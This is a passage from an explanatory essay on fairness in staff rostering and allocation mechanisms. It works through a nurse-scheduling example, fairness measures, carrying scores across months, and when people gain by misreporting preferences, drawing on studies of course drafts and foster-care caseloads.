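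Perfectly balanced work can still leave staff with unequal penalties. If the ward uses each of the three rosters for one long weekend, Ana, Ben and Chloe each work one Friday, one Saturday and one Sunday, but their total penalties are 6, 8 and 17.

Many schedulers respond by spreading "unpopular" shifts evenly, which assumes that people dislike the same shifts. In the example, Sunday is the worst night for Ben and Chloe, while Ana minds Saturday most. Wolbeck notes that some employees are glad to work nights for the extra pay and others mainly want their evenings free. An equal share would then give the first group fewer nights than they want and the second group more. A shift may also be unpopular for good reason, such as disrupting sleep, and staff who volunteer for it may underestimate the harm. A ward might reasonably limit such shifts for everyone, but mainly to protect their health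 rather than to satisfy their preferences.

Fuchs and colleagues give the example of dividing 18 night shifts among six physicians. Equal treatment means three nights each. Treatment based on individual circumstances could justify many other divisions, depending on which circumstances count. A middle course is to treat people equally within groups, so that two senior physicians work no nights, two junior physicians work four each, and two residents work five each. The residents can then compare themselves with each other, but this doesn't show that the difference between groups is fair. Fuchs and colleagues also mention a study in which nine employees could choose how the scheduler should treat them. Six chose equal treatment, and three chose treatment based on their individual preferences.

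The choice also affects what a hospital has to know. It can count weekends worked without asking anyone, but a measure of satisfaction depends on what staff report, and they may have reason to exaggerate. Wolbeck recommends considering both workload and wishes. That seems right, but the scheduler must still decide how many refused requests are as bad as one extra night shift.

### Tests on real wards

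In *Investigation of fairness measures for nurse rostering* (2012), Smet, Martin and colleagues compared the sum with the min-max rule on data from four wards in two Belgian hospitals: emergency, geriatrics, psychiatry and reception. They tested each ward once with identical contracts for all nurses and once with individual contracts. The min-max rule spread penalties more evenly in all eight cases. In the emergency ward with identical contracts, for example, the standard deviation fell from 19% of the average penalty to 7%.

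The effect on the total was less consistent. The total penalty rose by 28–31% in three cases and 6% in a fourth, but fell by 2–22% in the others. A fall should be impossible, because no roster can have a lower total than the one that minimizes it. The researchers used a heuristic with a ten-minute limit, and it evidently hadn't found that roster. So their figures reflect the quality of the search as well as the effect of fairness on the total.

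Ouelhadj and colleagues also tested the min-max rule in 2012, using a heuristic in which several software agents search for a roster. Wolbeck reports that both studies found much fairer rosters "without affecting schedule quality". This description is too generous to the min-max rule, at least for the study by Smet and colleagues, given the increases of around 30%.

In *Cooperative Search for Fair Nurse Rosters*, Martin, Ouelhadj and colleagues (2013) then compared five objectives on the same four types of ward, again with both kinds of contract. The wards had 19 to 27 nurses. Twelve search programs worked in parallel and exchanged promising combinations of assignments. The researchers ran each objective 20 times per case and judged the results by Jain's index. Their versions of mean deviation and range also included the total penalty.

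| Objective | Jain's index, average of the eight cases | Change in total penalty compared with minimizing the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.53 | – |
| Sum of squares | 0.59 | −90% to +85% |
| Range plus total | 0.80 | −7% to +62% |
| Mean deviation plus total | 0.98 | +19% to +601% |
| Min-max rule | 0.98 | +18% to +643% |

Mean deviation and the min-max rule both produced far more even rosters than the sum, which Martin and colleagues conclude was the least fair. They also conclude that mean deviation was the fairest, but that finding is less reliable. Mean deviation scored highest in five of the eight cases and tied with the min-max rule in a sixth, while the min-max rule did better in both reception cases and averaged slightly higher across all eight, at 0.980 against 0.977.

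Jain's index measures evenness, so using it for this comparison favours objectives that aim for evenness. It ranks (4, 4, 4) above (2, 3, 5), for example. This can be misleading, as the results for the sum of squares show. In the reception ward with identical contracts, minimizing squares produced a total penalty 82% lower than minimizing the sum did, but a Jain's index of only 0.11, compared with 0.63 for the sum. A score of 0.11 is about what the index gives when two of the 19 nurses share the whole penalty equally and the other 17 have none. The index doesn't measure whether those two were any worse off than they would have been under the sum.

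The huge percentages in the last column may also be misleading. As in the earlier study, optimizing for some other objectives produced a lower total than trying to minimize the total directly, so the baseline was sometimes far from the true minimum. The totals also include points for having too few or too many staff on a shift. Some of the increase may therefore have fallen on patients or the hospital's budget instead of on nurses.

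In 2011, Constantino, de Melo and colleagues reported a much larger test in *A Heuristic Algorithm For Nurse Scheduling With Balanced Preference Satisfaction*. They ran two versions of one heuristic on 248,640 benchmark problems. The first minimized the total penalty, and the second minimized the highest individual penalty. The second version narrowed the average gap between the best-off and worst-off nurse by 24–38%, depending on problem size.

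Most of the narrowing came from making the best-off nurse worse off. For four-week rosters with 30 nurses, the lowest penalty rose from 44.6 to 56.3 on average, while the highest fell only from 79.0 to 77.5, so the best-off nurse's loss accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the change in the gap. Across all problem sizes, the worst-off nurse's penalty fell by 2–5% and the best-off nurse's rose by 11–28%. Some of what the best-off nurse lost may have gone to people in the middle, but Constantino and colleagues report only the two extremes. The narrower gap is a clear success for anyone who values equality for its own sake, but rather disappointing for someone who mainly wants to help the worst-off.

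### What does fairness cost?

Economists and operations researchers call the total utility lost by choosing a fairer outcome the price of fairness, after a 2011 paper by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis. In the example, choosing (2, 3, 5) over (0, 1, 8) lowers total utility from 21 to 20, or about 5%, and choosing (4, 4, 4) lowers it to 18, or 14%. The same choices raise the total penalty by 11% and 33%, because it starts at 9 instead of 21. A large percentage increase in penalties can therefore mean a small loss of well-being if the penalties were low to begin with.

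Fairness worsens the total only slightly when many rosters have nearly the same total, since a fairness measure can then choose among them. This seems to be common. Wolbeck reports that Jütte, Müller and Thonemann spread unpopular start times much more evenly among railway crews at roughly the minimum cost. Stolletz and Brunner found that fairness among physicians raised costs only slightly, though it made the computation take much longer. In both cases the cost is mainly money that the employer spends. When the total consists of staff's own penalties, a fairer roster requires colleagues to give up some of their wishes.

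The first gains in equality can add far less to the total penalty than the last ones. In Martin and colleagues' psychiatry ward with identical contracts, the range objective raised Jain's index from 0.61 to 0.91 and the total penalty by only 1.5%. The mean deviation objective raised the index to almost 1, but more than quadrupled the total penalty. A ward would have to value equality highly to think the further gain was worth the extra penalty.

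Fairness tends to require staff to give up more wishes when constraints leave few ways to help the worst-off. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the conflict comes from the safety rule. Without it, (2, 1, 4) would be the best roster by the sum, the sum of squares and Nash welfare, although (4, 4, 4) would still be best by the range. So before asking staff to give up wishes for fairness, a manager should check whether the hard constraint behind the conflict is necessary. Training Chloe sooner might improve fairness more than any choice of formula.

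In *Is Equality always desirable?*, Breugem, Dollevoet and Huisman (2017) make the trade-off explicit for railway crews. They fix a level of fairness in advance, then look for attractive rosters that respect it. In the nurses' case, a ward could limit the range and minimize the total within that limit. A limit below 3 gives (4, 4, 4), a limit from 3 up to just below 8 gives (2, 3, 5), and a limit of 8 or more gives (0, 1, 8). The manager can then see how much each level of equality would add to the total before choosing one.

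### What schedulers use

Researchers have never settled on one measure of fairness. Wolbeck's review, which covers work from 1976 to 2019, lists 13 approaches that consider fairness within a single planning period. Seven use the min-max rule, either alone or alongside other objectives, and others use the range, mean deviation or standard deviation. Most aim to even out workload, rest times, weekends or unpopular shifts, and fewer consider individual requests. Combining measures can help. Lavygina, Welsh and Crispin, for example, got better physician rosters by minimizing both the total penalty and its standard deviation than by minimizing either alone.

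Fuchs and colleagues reviewed 97 papers on hospitals, published between 2013 and 2024. Some of the models they describe impose fairness as a hard constraint, for example by limiting how many more shifts one person may work than another. This is easy to explain to staff, but a strict limit may rule out every roster and a loose one may have no effect. Other models make fairness part of the objective, usually by adding it to efficiency with a weight that somebody has chosen, as the Suita waterworks does for public holidays. Only a few models let the planner choose among several rosters that balance fairness and other aims differently.

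Only two of the 97 papers explicitly consider whether employees receive a fair share of overtime pay or other money. Fuchs and colleagues suggest this may be because most staff have fixed salaries. But if one nurse wants more paid nights and another wants fewer, both could gain from an unequal division, which a model that only counts nights would treat as unfair.

Most of the papers also judge their rosters only by the measure their program optimized. A program that minimizes the range will produce rosters with a small range. Fuchs and colleagues recommend checking the result with a separate measure, which takes almost no extra computing. Jain's index is one of the measures they suggest, but for the reasons above, it would need another figure beside it, such as the worst-off person's penalty, to show whether a more equal roster had helped anyone.

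## How do schedulers even out unfairness over time?

A single month is often too short to divide work or grant wishes fairly. Suppose a department has seven physicians and needs one on duty each night. In a 30-day month, two physicians have to work five nights and the others four. If the same two take the extra night every time, after twelve such months they will have worked 60 nights each and their colleagues 48.

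One reason unfairness may not even out on its own is that people's wishes recur, so the same people can lose out each month. If each possible schedule carries the same penalties for Ana, Ben and Chloe every month, a program that minimizes the sum will always choose (0, 1, 8), and after a year their total penalties will be 0, 12 and 96.

The software can also favour the same people by accident. When several rosters have the same total penalty, the solver's choice among them may depend on how it works internally. Gross (2019) tested this in *Preference-based physician scheduling in hospitals*, a dissertation at the University of Augsburg, with simulated requests from 85 physicians over 24 months. With one solver, the physicians numbered around 34 did best and those with high numbers rarely got anything they asked for. With another, satisfaction rose almost steadily with a physician's number.

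Schedulers can plan further ahead. Gross describes a method by Carrasco that draws up a whole year of overnight duties for a Spanish hospital, but people join, leave and change their holidays during the year. *The Work Task Variation Problem* notes that a fixed rotation also eventually evens out unfairness, but it ignores individual wishes. Schedulers can instead keep making monthly rosters and carry forward a record of how each person has fared.

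### A second month for Ana, Ben and Chloe

Suppose the ward used (0, 1, 8) last month. This month it divides each nurse's past penalty by 8, adds 1, and multiplies that nurse's new penalties by the resulting weight. Ana's weight is 1, Ben's is 1.125 and Chloe's is 2.

| Roster | Weighted penalties (Ana, Ben, Chloe) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 8) | 0, 1.125, 16 | 17.125 |
| (2, 3, 5) | 2, 3.375, 10 | 15.375 |
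| (4, 4, 4) | 4, 4.5, 8 | 16.5 |

The program now chooses (2, 3, 5). Over the two months the nurses' penalties add up to (2, 4, 13), compared with (0, 2, 16) if the ward had used the first roster twice. Chloe is three points better off, and the other two are four points worse off between them.

The weights are essential. If the ward added last month's penalties to this month's without weights and minimized the total, it would choose (0, 1, 8) again, because last month's penalties add the same nine points to every option. Applying the min-max rule to the two-month totals would work, but the ward would then choose (4, 4, 4), which brings Chloe's total down to 12.

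The divisor of 8 is also a choice. Any divisor between 3.5 and 22 leads the ward to choose (2, 3, 5). With a larger one, last month counts for too little to change the decision, and with a smaller one the ward would choose (4, 4, 4).

The ward also has to decide how far back to look. If it adds up all past penalties, it will choose (2, 3, 5) in the third month and every month after that. If it looks back only one month, (2, 3, 5) leaves the three weights so close together that the program returns to (0, 1, 8) in the third month. It then alternates between the two rosters as long as the penalties stay the same, and Chloe has a terrible weekend every other month.

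### What schedulers carry forward

Schedulers have tried to even out unfairness over time since preference scheduling began. In *Nurse Scheduling Using Mathematical Programming*, Miller, Pierskalla and Rath gave each nurse an "aversion index", which recorded whether the nurse had previously had bad schedules. Wolbeck explains that the penalty for giving a nurse a pattern of shifts depended on both this index and the nurse's preferences. Two nurses who disliked a pattern equally could therefore have different penalties for it.

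Bard and Purnomo's *Preference scheduling for nurses using column generation* (2005) uses weights that grow exponentially with the number of violated preferences. For example, if each violation doubles the weight of the next, three violations for one nurse give a total penalty of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, while one violation for each of three nurses gives 3. Reviewers disagree about which violations count. Wolbeck describes the weights as growing with previous violations, which would compensate a nurse for past bad months. Gross describes them as stopping any one nurse from having too many violations, which would work within a single roster, much like the sum of squares. On realistic four-week problems, the method took under four minutes to find rosters averaging less than 0.3 violations per nurse.

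Other systems keep a running score for each person. Wolbeck lists one by Bester and colleagues that accumulates nurses' satisfaction, and one by De Landtsheer and colleagues that accumulates physicians' discomfort. In all, eight of the approaches in Wolbeck's review consider earlier periods. A 1993 system by Gierl and colleagues also stored information about the fairness of past rosters and used it to make new ones. Gross's dissertation describes this system, but wrongly says that no previous work in health care had considered earlier periods.

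Schedulers can combine a running score with a way for people to show which wishes matter most. Alsheddy and Tsang (2009), in *Empowerment-based Workforce Scheduling Problem*, studied technicians who travel between jobs. Each technician submits one plan a day, such as working only in a certain area. The program maximizes Σ*y*ᵣ*ω*ᵣ alongside the number of jobs done, where *y*ᵣ is 1 if technician *r* gets the plan and 0 otherwise, and *ω*ᵣ is a weight between 0 and 1. The 2009 prototype gave everyone the same weight, so a technician whose plans had been turned down all week had no better chance on Friday.

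Alsheddy and Tsang (2011) tested their later system in extensive computer experiments in *Empowerment scheduling for a field workforce*. It uses what they call a market-like mechanism to set the penalty for refusing each request. Employees set their priorities within a period by spreading 100 points over their wishes. To deal with unfairness between periods, the system also calculates a "power score" for each employee, which Wolbeck says tracks how well the system has met that person's preferences over several periods. The employer decides in advance how much efficiency to give up for the sake of employees' plans.

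### A satisfaction score for physicians

The most detailed test of carrying scores forward is a study by Gross, Brunner and Blobner, published in 2019 and reprinted in Gross's dissertation. It concerns an anesthesiology department at a German university hospital, where about 100 physicians cover six overnight duties a day. Physicians can ask to work a particular duty or to have a particular night off. For each physician, the program calculates

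*σ* = granted requests ÷ days in the month

and combines it with the score *ŝ* carried over from earlier months:

*s* = 0.8*σ* + 0.2*ŝ*

Refusing one of that physician's requests then adds 2 − *s* to the objective, so the penalty is larger for refusing someone who has had little granted. Filling the duties always takes priority over granting requests.

Suppose two physicians both start a 28-day month with a score of 0.25. One has seven requests granted and ends the month at 0.25 again, while the other has none granted and falls to 0.05. Next month, the penalty for refusing a request is 1.75 for the first physician and 1.95 for the second, which is enough to favor the second if their requests clash. But since the penalty always lies between 1 and 2, one physician's request can never outweigh two colleagues' requests, however badly the past few months have gone.

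The researchers compared three versions of the program. One ignored history and gave everyone the same weight. Another updated the scores after each month, as in this example. The third updated them while building the roster, so each refusal immediately raised the penalty for refusing the same physician again.

On 24 months of real requests, the three versions differed by less than 1%. The program could grant 97% of the requests because physicians could see what their colleagues had already asked for, and the department's culture discouraged competing requests. Some conflicts may not appear in this data. A physician who wanted Saturday but saw that a colleague had already asked for it might have requested nothing, and the program can't compensate physicians for preferences they didn't enter.

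The researchers therefore also generated artificial requests. In the most extreme case, every request was for a duty that at least one other physician wanted on the same date.

| | No history | Scores updated after each month | Scores updated while building the roster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance between physicians' two-year averages | 0.004346 | 0.000433 (−90%) | 0.000015 (−99.65%) |
| Average variance from month to month | 0.001876 | 0.012093 (+545%) | 0.000423 (−77%) |

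Six duties a day among 85 physicians come to about two each per month. When the program didn't use history, the standard deviation between physicians was also about two granted requests a month, so some got far more than their share and others almost nothing. The standard deviation fell to about 0.6 when the program updated the scores after each month, and to about 0.1 when it updated them while building the roster.

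Updating the weights after each month made individual physicians' results swing. A physician who had a bad month gained a high weight, then had a good month and lost it. The same thing happens to Chloe when the ward looks back only one month. The version without history was steadier, but partly because some physicians got almost nothing every month.

The third version did best on both measures, and Gross recommends it in all cases. But its success may owe more to spreading refusals within each month than to tracking them across months. For a physician who makes ten requests in a 28-day month and starts with a score of 0.25, refusing the first request adds about 1.69 to the objective, and refusing the tenth adds about 2.21. The objective therefore favors spreading refusals within each month, even without data on earlier ones. The study didn't test this effect without the carried-over score,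 so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from each. It also measured fairness with the same score that the program used, and the researchers leave open whether physicians with higher scores are actually more satisfied.

Gross later added a similar score for workload, the number of duties divided by the number of days. Tracking workload cut the variance between physicians' long-run averages by 99.8% when the program ignored requests, but by only about 20% in most tests when granting requests took priority. Some physicians ask for more duties than others, so a program that grants their requests can't also give everyone the same amount of work.

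### Hard cases

A newcomer has no history, and an obvious starting value, such as zero, can be unfair. Suppose the ward adds up all past penalties, and Ana leaves after a year, when Ben has a total of 34 and Chloe has 63. Dina replaces Ana and has the same penalties for each night as Ana did, but her total starts at zero. The program would have chosen (2, 3, 5) if Ana had stayed. With Dina, it chooses (4, 4, 4) two months in a row, so Dina gets the worst possible night both times because she is new. Starting Dina at the average of the other two totals would avoid this.

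Gross gives newcomers a score of 1, the highest possible, as if they had just had a request granted every day. In the simulated department, the average score could hardly exceed 0.07. If the program updates scores after each month, a newcomer's requests would therefore count for about half as much as a typical colleague's in the first month. The effect fades quickly because only a fifth of the old score carries over at each update.

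This rapid fading causes a different problem for clashes that happen once a year, such as Christmas. By December, the previous Christmas roster has practically no effect on the score, so the same person could work every Christmas without gaining any priority. Gross chose rapid fading because physicians probably remember how they were treated for only a month or two, but they seem likely to remember a Christmas roster for longer.

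People who ask for little get high priority under this score, because it treats a missing request like a refused one. A physician who asks for four things in a 28-day month and gets them all scores 0.14. One who asks for twenty and gets ten scores 0.36. The first physician has priority next month, despite having had every request granted. The researchers designed the score this way so that nobody could gain by submitting requests that were bound to fail. Favoring people who ask for little probably does little harm, since the priority has no effect until they request something, and a person who rarely asks may well have a good reason when they do.

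This scoring is harder to defend when someone asks only for popular days. Say Joan asks for all four Saturdays off and gets one, while Amira asks for eight weekdays off that nobody else wants and gets them all. Joan's score is 0.04 and Amira's is 0.29. If both want the same Saturday next month, the program favours Joan, who has already had a Saturday off, over Amira, who hasn't, so Amira's flexibility counts against her. The ward could instead weight each granted request by how many colleagues wanted the same day, so that one Saturday might count for more than several unpopular Tuesdays.

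Finally, every available night may be bad for a particular nurse. Chloe's penalty is never below 4, so her total keeps growing whatever the ward does. If the ward counts full penalties, she has the highest weight every month, and the program never assigns her Sunday again. If it counts only the excess over each nurse's best night, her total is smaller, and she works Sunday again in the third and seventh months. The ward can't tell which way of counting is fairer by keeping records for longer, and a wrong choice affects every later roster.

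## When does it pay to misreport preferences?

All the methods described so far treat the staff's reported penalties as true. But a nurse who understands the program may get a better roster by reporting false ones. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting preferences, whatever everyone else reports. If even one person could gain by lying in one situation, the rule is not strategyproof.

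Minimizing the total penalty can reward misreporting. If everyone reports truthfully, the program chooses a roster with penalties of 0 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 8 for Chloe, who works Sunday. If Chloe reports a Sunday penalty of 10 instead of 8, the program chooses a roster with true penalties of 2, 3 and 5, which lowers hers from 8 to 5. Ana can then restore the first roster by reporting a Sunday penalty of 5 instead of 2.

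| Chloe's reported penalty for Sunday | Ana's reported penalty for Sunday | Reported total of (0, 1, 8) | Reported total of (2, 3, 5) | Reported total of (4, 4, 4) | Roster chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (true) | 2 (true) | 9 | 10 | 12 | (0, 1, 8) |
| 10 | 2 (true) | 11 | 10 | 12 | (2, 3, 5) |
| 10 | 5 | 11 | 13 | 12 | (0, 1, 8) |
| 12 | 5 | 13 | 13 | 12 | (4, 4, 4) |

In the last row, Chloe has raised her report again. Ana works Saturday, her least favourite night, whereas a truthful report would have given her Sunday. So exaggerating can backfire, and people who do it have to guess what their colleagues will report. The ward ends up with a true total of 12 when it could have had 9, even though its program worked perfectly.

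People can also gain by misreporting under the other fairness formulas. Under the min-max rule the ward would choose (4, 4, 4), but if Ana reports 6 instead of 4 for Saturday, it chooses (2, 3, 5) and her penalty falls from 4 to 2. This rule is especially easy to exploit because it depends only on the highest penalty, so one inflated number can determine the result. Nash welfare favours (2, 3, 5), but Chloe can get Friday by understating her penalty for it. If she claims not to mind Friday at all, the product for (4, 4, 4) rises from 216 to 360.

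Carrying scores forward from month to month creates more ways to gain by misreporting. If the ward gives more weight to people with high past penalties, exaggerating a penalty can help someone next month even if it doesn't affect this month's schedule. Gross's score for physicians, which counts only granted requests, avoids this but may reward leaving requests out. A physician who will probably get a quiet Tuesday off anyway can save priority for a popular Saturday by not requesting the Tuesday.

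### Do point budgets help?

An obvious remedy is to give everyone the same number of points, as Alsheddy and Tsang do by giving each employee 100. Limiting how many days a physician can mark as undesired works similarly.

Suppose each nurse has 12 points to spread over the three nights, and the program minimizes the total. Honest nurses would scale their penalties to add up to 12. Rounded to half points, that gives:

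| | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Ben | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Chloe | 3 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

The roster (0, 1, 8) now totals 7, (2, 3, 5) totals 12 and (4, 4, 4) totals 17, so Chloe works Sunday. If she puts all 12 of her points on Sunday, the totals become 13.5, 8.5 and 14, and she works Saturday instead.

The budget does limit what she can achieve. Without it, she could get Friday, her favourite night, by reporting 10 for Saturday and 12 for Sunday. With only 12 points, she can't get Friday whatever she reports, if the others are honest. The budget also limits Ana, who doesn't have enough points to win Friday back.

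A budget limits how much people can exaggerate, but they can still gain by placing their points strategically. Points help most on a contested day that the person might win. They do nothing for a day that nobody else wants or one that the person has no chance of getting. Many business schools let students bid for courses, and *The Quest Draft* (Hoshino and Raible-Clark, 2014) describes such auctions as easy to manipulate and bad for students' overall welfare.

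### Choosing in turn

Serial dictatorship is strategyproof because a person's report affects neither their place in the order nor the options left when their turn comes. The report only determines which of those options they get. A truthful report gets them the one they like best, so a false report can't get them anything better and may get them something worse.

The order can be random or follow seniority. A random order gives everyone the same chance of going first. Pycia and Troyan (2016) show that random serial dictatorship is the only mechanism that is efficient, fair and simple to play, under their definitions of those terms, and suggest that this explains its popularity. Airlines' preferential bidding uses seniority, and is strategyproof as long as pilots can express what they want in their bids and a pilot's own bid doesn't affect which schedules are open to them.

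Real systems can break these conditions in several ways, such as by letting people state a wish as a hard constraint. Suppose Ana chooses first, then Ben, then Chloe. If Chloe marks Sunday as impossible, only (2, 3, 5) and (4, 4, 4) remain. Ana can no longer have Friday, so she takes Sunday, and Chloe's true penalty falls from 8 to 5 even though she chooses last. A ward that uses seniority therefore needs some check on what counts as impossible.

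Swaps after the roster is out can also give staff a reason to lie about their preferences. A senior nurse who doesn't care about having Saturday off might still choose it, knowing that a colleague will offer something good in return.

A third problem arises when demand determines which options are offered. Quest University, a small Canadian college, used to open registration at 4:30 p.m., and whoever clicked first got all four of their courses for the semester. The most popular courses were often full by 4:31. Hoshino and Raible-Clark, a faculty member and a student there, describe this as a serial dictatorship that rewarded whoever knew where the fastest Wi-Fi was. A few days later, the university also cancelled courses with few students. Many students who wanted an unpopular course therefore registered for a popular one in the same month, then switched once they knew the unpopular one would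 run. As a result, some courses were cancelled that would have run if everyone had registered for the courses they wanted.

### What seniority costs junior people

Choosing by seniority can leave junior people with very little. In the nurses' example, if Ana or Ben is the most senior, Chloe gets a penalty of 8 every time. If the ward draws a new order each month, she goes first a third of the time and her average penalty falls to 6.7, which is still worse for her than (2, 3, 5).

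Quest's replacement system shows the effect on a larger scale. Since late 2013, a computer has picked one course at a time for each student from a ranked list, but all fourth-year students finish choosing before any third-year student starts, and so on down. Hoshino and Raible-Clark added up the ranks each student had given to the courses they got in each of four months, so a score of 4 means a first choice every month. Every fourth-year student scored 4. The averages were 4.48 for third-years, 5.98 for second-years and 7.52 for first-years. Another 38 of the 550 students, all in their first or second year, had no course in one month, mostly because they had listed too few alternatives.

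The university put older students first because they need particular courses to graduate. First-years who stay will get the same priority in three years. Junior pilots or nurses may wait much longer, and some will leave before their turn comes.

### The Harvard course draft

The best evidence on how people behave under a rule that isn't strategyproof comes from Harvard Business School. *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem* (Budish and Cantillon, 2012) studies how the school allocates about 9,000 seats in elective courses to some 900 students, who take ten courses each. Each student submits a ranked list of courses. A computer goes through the students in random order, giving each the highest course on their list that still has room. It reverses the order after each round until everyone has ten courses.

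Using an early pick on a course that will still have seats later is a waste. Suppose a ward gave out days off this way, and Joan most wanted a Tuesday that nobody else had asked for, then a popular Saturday. If she listed Tuesday first, Saturday might be gone by the second round. Listing Saturday first would give her a good chance of getting both, but Amira, who wanted Saturday most, might not get it.

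Researchers usually see only the preferences people submit, not their true preferences, but Budish and Cantillon had data on both. In May 2005 the school asked students to name their five favourite courses in a voluntary poll that had no direct effect on course allocation. In July the students submitted the lists that were used to allocate courses. Budish and Cantillon could compare the two for 456 students.

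The 2010 version of *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem* reports that demand changed significantly between May and July for 41 of 83 courses. Demand generally rose for popular courses and fell for unpopular ones. Of the 47 courses that hadn't filled up in a trial run, 26 dropped in students' rankings and none rose. Of the six that were at least three times oversubscribed, five rose and none dropped.

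A further poll the next January suggests that the July lists didn't differ from the May poll simply because students had learned which courses were good. Students no longer had any reason to be strategic in January, and demand differed from the May poll for only 16% of courses. Only 163 students answered, which makes differences harder to detect, but most of the pattern by popularity had also disappeared. About 82% of students had submitted July lists consistent with playing the draft as well as they could.

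The economists then simulated the outcomes of the draft with truthful lists, the draft with the lists students actually submitted, and random serial dictatorship, in which each student picks all ten courses at once. The results are in the *Web Appendix for "The Multi-unit Assignment Problem"* (Budish and Cantillon, 2011).

| | Students who got their favourite course | Average rank of a student's ten courses (5.5 is perfect) | Students who got their ten favourites |
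|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, if everyone were truthful | 82.2% | 7.66 | 1.5% |
| Draft, as students played it | 63.3% | 7.99 | 2.2% |
| Random serial dictatorship | 49.0% | 8.74 | 29.7% |

Strategic lists made popular courses fill up sooner, often with students who wanted something else more. In the 2010 version, the two most popular courses were the true first choice of half the students but came first on 68% of the submitted lists. About a quarter of the seats in those two courses went to students who preferred another course. Some students also took the risk of ranking a favourite low and then missed it. After the draft, students could have traded about 15% of all seats to everyone's benefit, or 6% under the economists' strictest assumptions.

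These figures probably understate the manipulation, because the May poll covered only five courses. The economists filled in the rest of each student's "true" ranking from the July list, which was already strategic.

### Why the strategyproof rule did worse

Although manipulation did harm, the draft still gave more students their favourite course than the strategyproof alternative, random serial dictatorship, did. Budish and Cantillon attribute this to what they call callousness. Under random serial dictatorship, a student who chooses early takes ten courses at once. The tenth may be barely better than the eleventh for that student, but it may be someone else's first choice.

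A small example shows how this works. Amira and Joan each get two days off out of four, and value them as follows:

| | Saturday | Sunday | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Joan | 6 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

If Amira chooses both her days first, she takes Saturday and Sunday, worth 16 points to her, and Joan is left with 5. If Amira had taken Monday instead of Sunday, she would have lost one point and Joan would have gained five. But Joan has nothing to offer in exchange, so the outcome is Pareto efficient. If each chooses one day before either chooses a second, each gets her favourite, and the total is 25 instead of 21.

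Before they know who will go first, both women would do better with alternating turns. Each could expect 12.5, compared with 10.5 if the winner of a coin toss takes two days at once. This holds even if they don't mind risk, because the lucky person gains less than the unlucky one loses. Pareto efficiency is therefore a weak test for a rule that starts with a lottery, since every possible result can pass it even when the lottery as a whole is bad for everybody.

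The comparison depends on what students value. Random serial dictatorship gave nearly 30% of students their ten favourite courses, while the draft gave hardly anyone theirs, so a student who cared only about getting a perfect set would prefer the dictatorship. Without assumptions about how students weigh one course against another, the economists could not say which system a student would prefer for 98% of students. If students care about the average rank of their courses and are neutral about risk, between 81% and 93% would prefer the draft, depending on how one infers their true rankings. I think that assumption is closer to most people's preferences than an all-or-nothing view. A ward should probably make it too, since a nurse who gets four of five wishes is clearly better off than one who gets none.

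### A draft with a computer proxy

Budish and Cantillon then designed a new draft that keeps the alternating turns but has a computer strategize for the students. Students submit their true rankings, and the computer draws the order and picks courses for each student based on when each course will fill up. If a student's favourite will still have seats in round four, the computer waits until then to pick it and uses the early picks on courses that are about to fill up.

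When each course fills up depends on how the computer plays for everyone. The program therefore runs an ordinary draft, notes when each course fills up, works out every student's best play given those times, and runs the draft again. It repeats this until the times stop changing. A student who lies to the computer only makes it pursue the wrong courses. The proof assumes so many students that no single list affects when a course fills up, so it would be less reliable on a ward of 20 nurses.

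In simulations, the new draft did better than the one students actually played and worse than a truthful one. According to the web appendix, if students care about average rank and are neutral about risk, 60% would prefer the new draft and 39% the existing one. The new draft can't match the truthful one because the computer still picks popular courses early, just as the students did. But it removes students' mistakes and the advantage of being good at strategy.

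Quest University considered something similar after students discovered how to exploit its draft. In interviews, some students admitted that they had missed courses they wanted because they had ranked them too low. Hoshino and Raible-Clark proposed a computer proxy, but focus groups of students and faculty rejected it as too complicated. They also objected that it would help students whose main subject was unpopular, such as physics, because the computer could safely delay choosing their physics courses and try for places in psychology. These students could already do this by hand, but the proxy would have guaranteed them the advantage.

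### Equal caseloads and foster care

Unlike course allocation, staff scheduling on a ward usually has to give everyone the same amount of work. Highsmith (2026), in *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design*, studies how this requirement affects incentives, using American foster care as the main example. When a child comes into care, a supervisor assigns the case to a caseworker. Many agencies use rotation, in which the next case goes to whoever has waited longest.

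Rotation gives everyone the same number of cases, and nobody can manipulate it because it doesn't use their preferences. Its weakness is that it ignores which ages, languages and locations suit each caseworker. Highsmith quotes a survey in which one caseworker described having a baby die on their caseload years earlier. Their manager now asks before assigning them a case with a baby, which strict rotation would not allow.

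Highsmith proves that, over a long enough period, rotation is almost certain to be inefficient. Everyone eventually receives every type of case, so any two people who weigh the types differently could both gain from a trade. Suppose Elena finds a baby's case three times as rewarding as a teenager's, and Frank finds it twice as rewarding. Count a teenager's case as 1 for each of them. If Frank gives Elena two babies' cases for five teenagers' cases, Elena gains 6 and loses 5, and Frank gains 5 and loses 4.

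An obvious improvement would be to ask caseworkers what they prefer and assign cases accordingly, while keeping caseloads equal in the long run. But Highsmith proves that no mechanism can be efficient, balanced in the long run and strategyproof. The proof uses two workers with the same values as Elena and Frank, and goes roughly as follows:

1. Half the cases involve babies and half involve teenagers, and each case counts the same towards the caseload.
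2. As long as Frank has a few babies' cases and Elena has a few teenagers' cases, they can make the trade above. An efficient mechanism must therefore leave almost no such trades.
3. Balance gives each of them half of all cases. Together with efficiency, this means that Elena gets nearly all the babies and Frank nearly all the teenagers.
4. Now Frank claims to find a baby's case four times as rewarding as a teenager's. By the reports, he now has the stronger relative preference, so the mechanism has to give him the babies and Elena the teenagers.
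5. Frank truly values a baby's case at 2 and a teenager's at 1, so his lie has doubled the value of his caseload.

Balance prevents the mechanism from discouraging the lie by making Frank accept a different number of cases in return for the type he wants. A mechanism can have any two of the three properties. Rotation is balanced and strategyproof. Giving every case to one randomly chosen worker is efficient and strategyproof in Highsmith's model, which treats every case as worth having, but no agency would do this.

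### A market with artificial money

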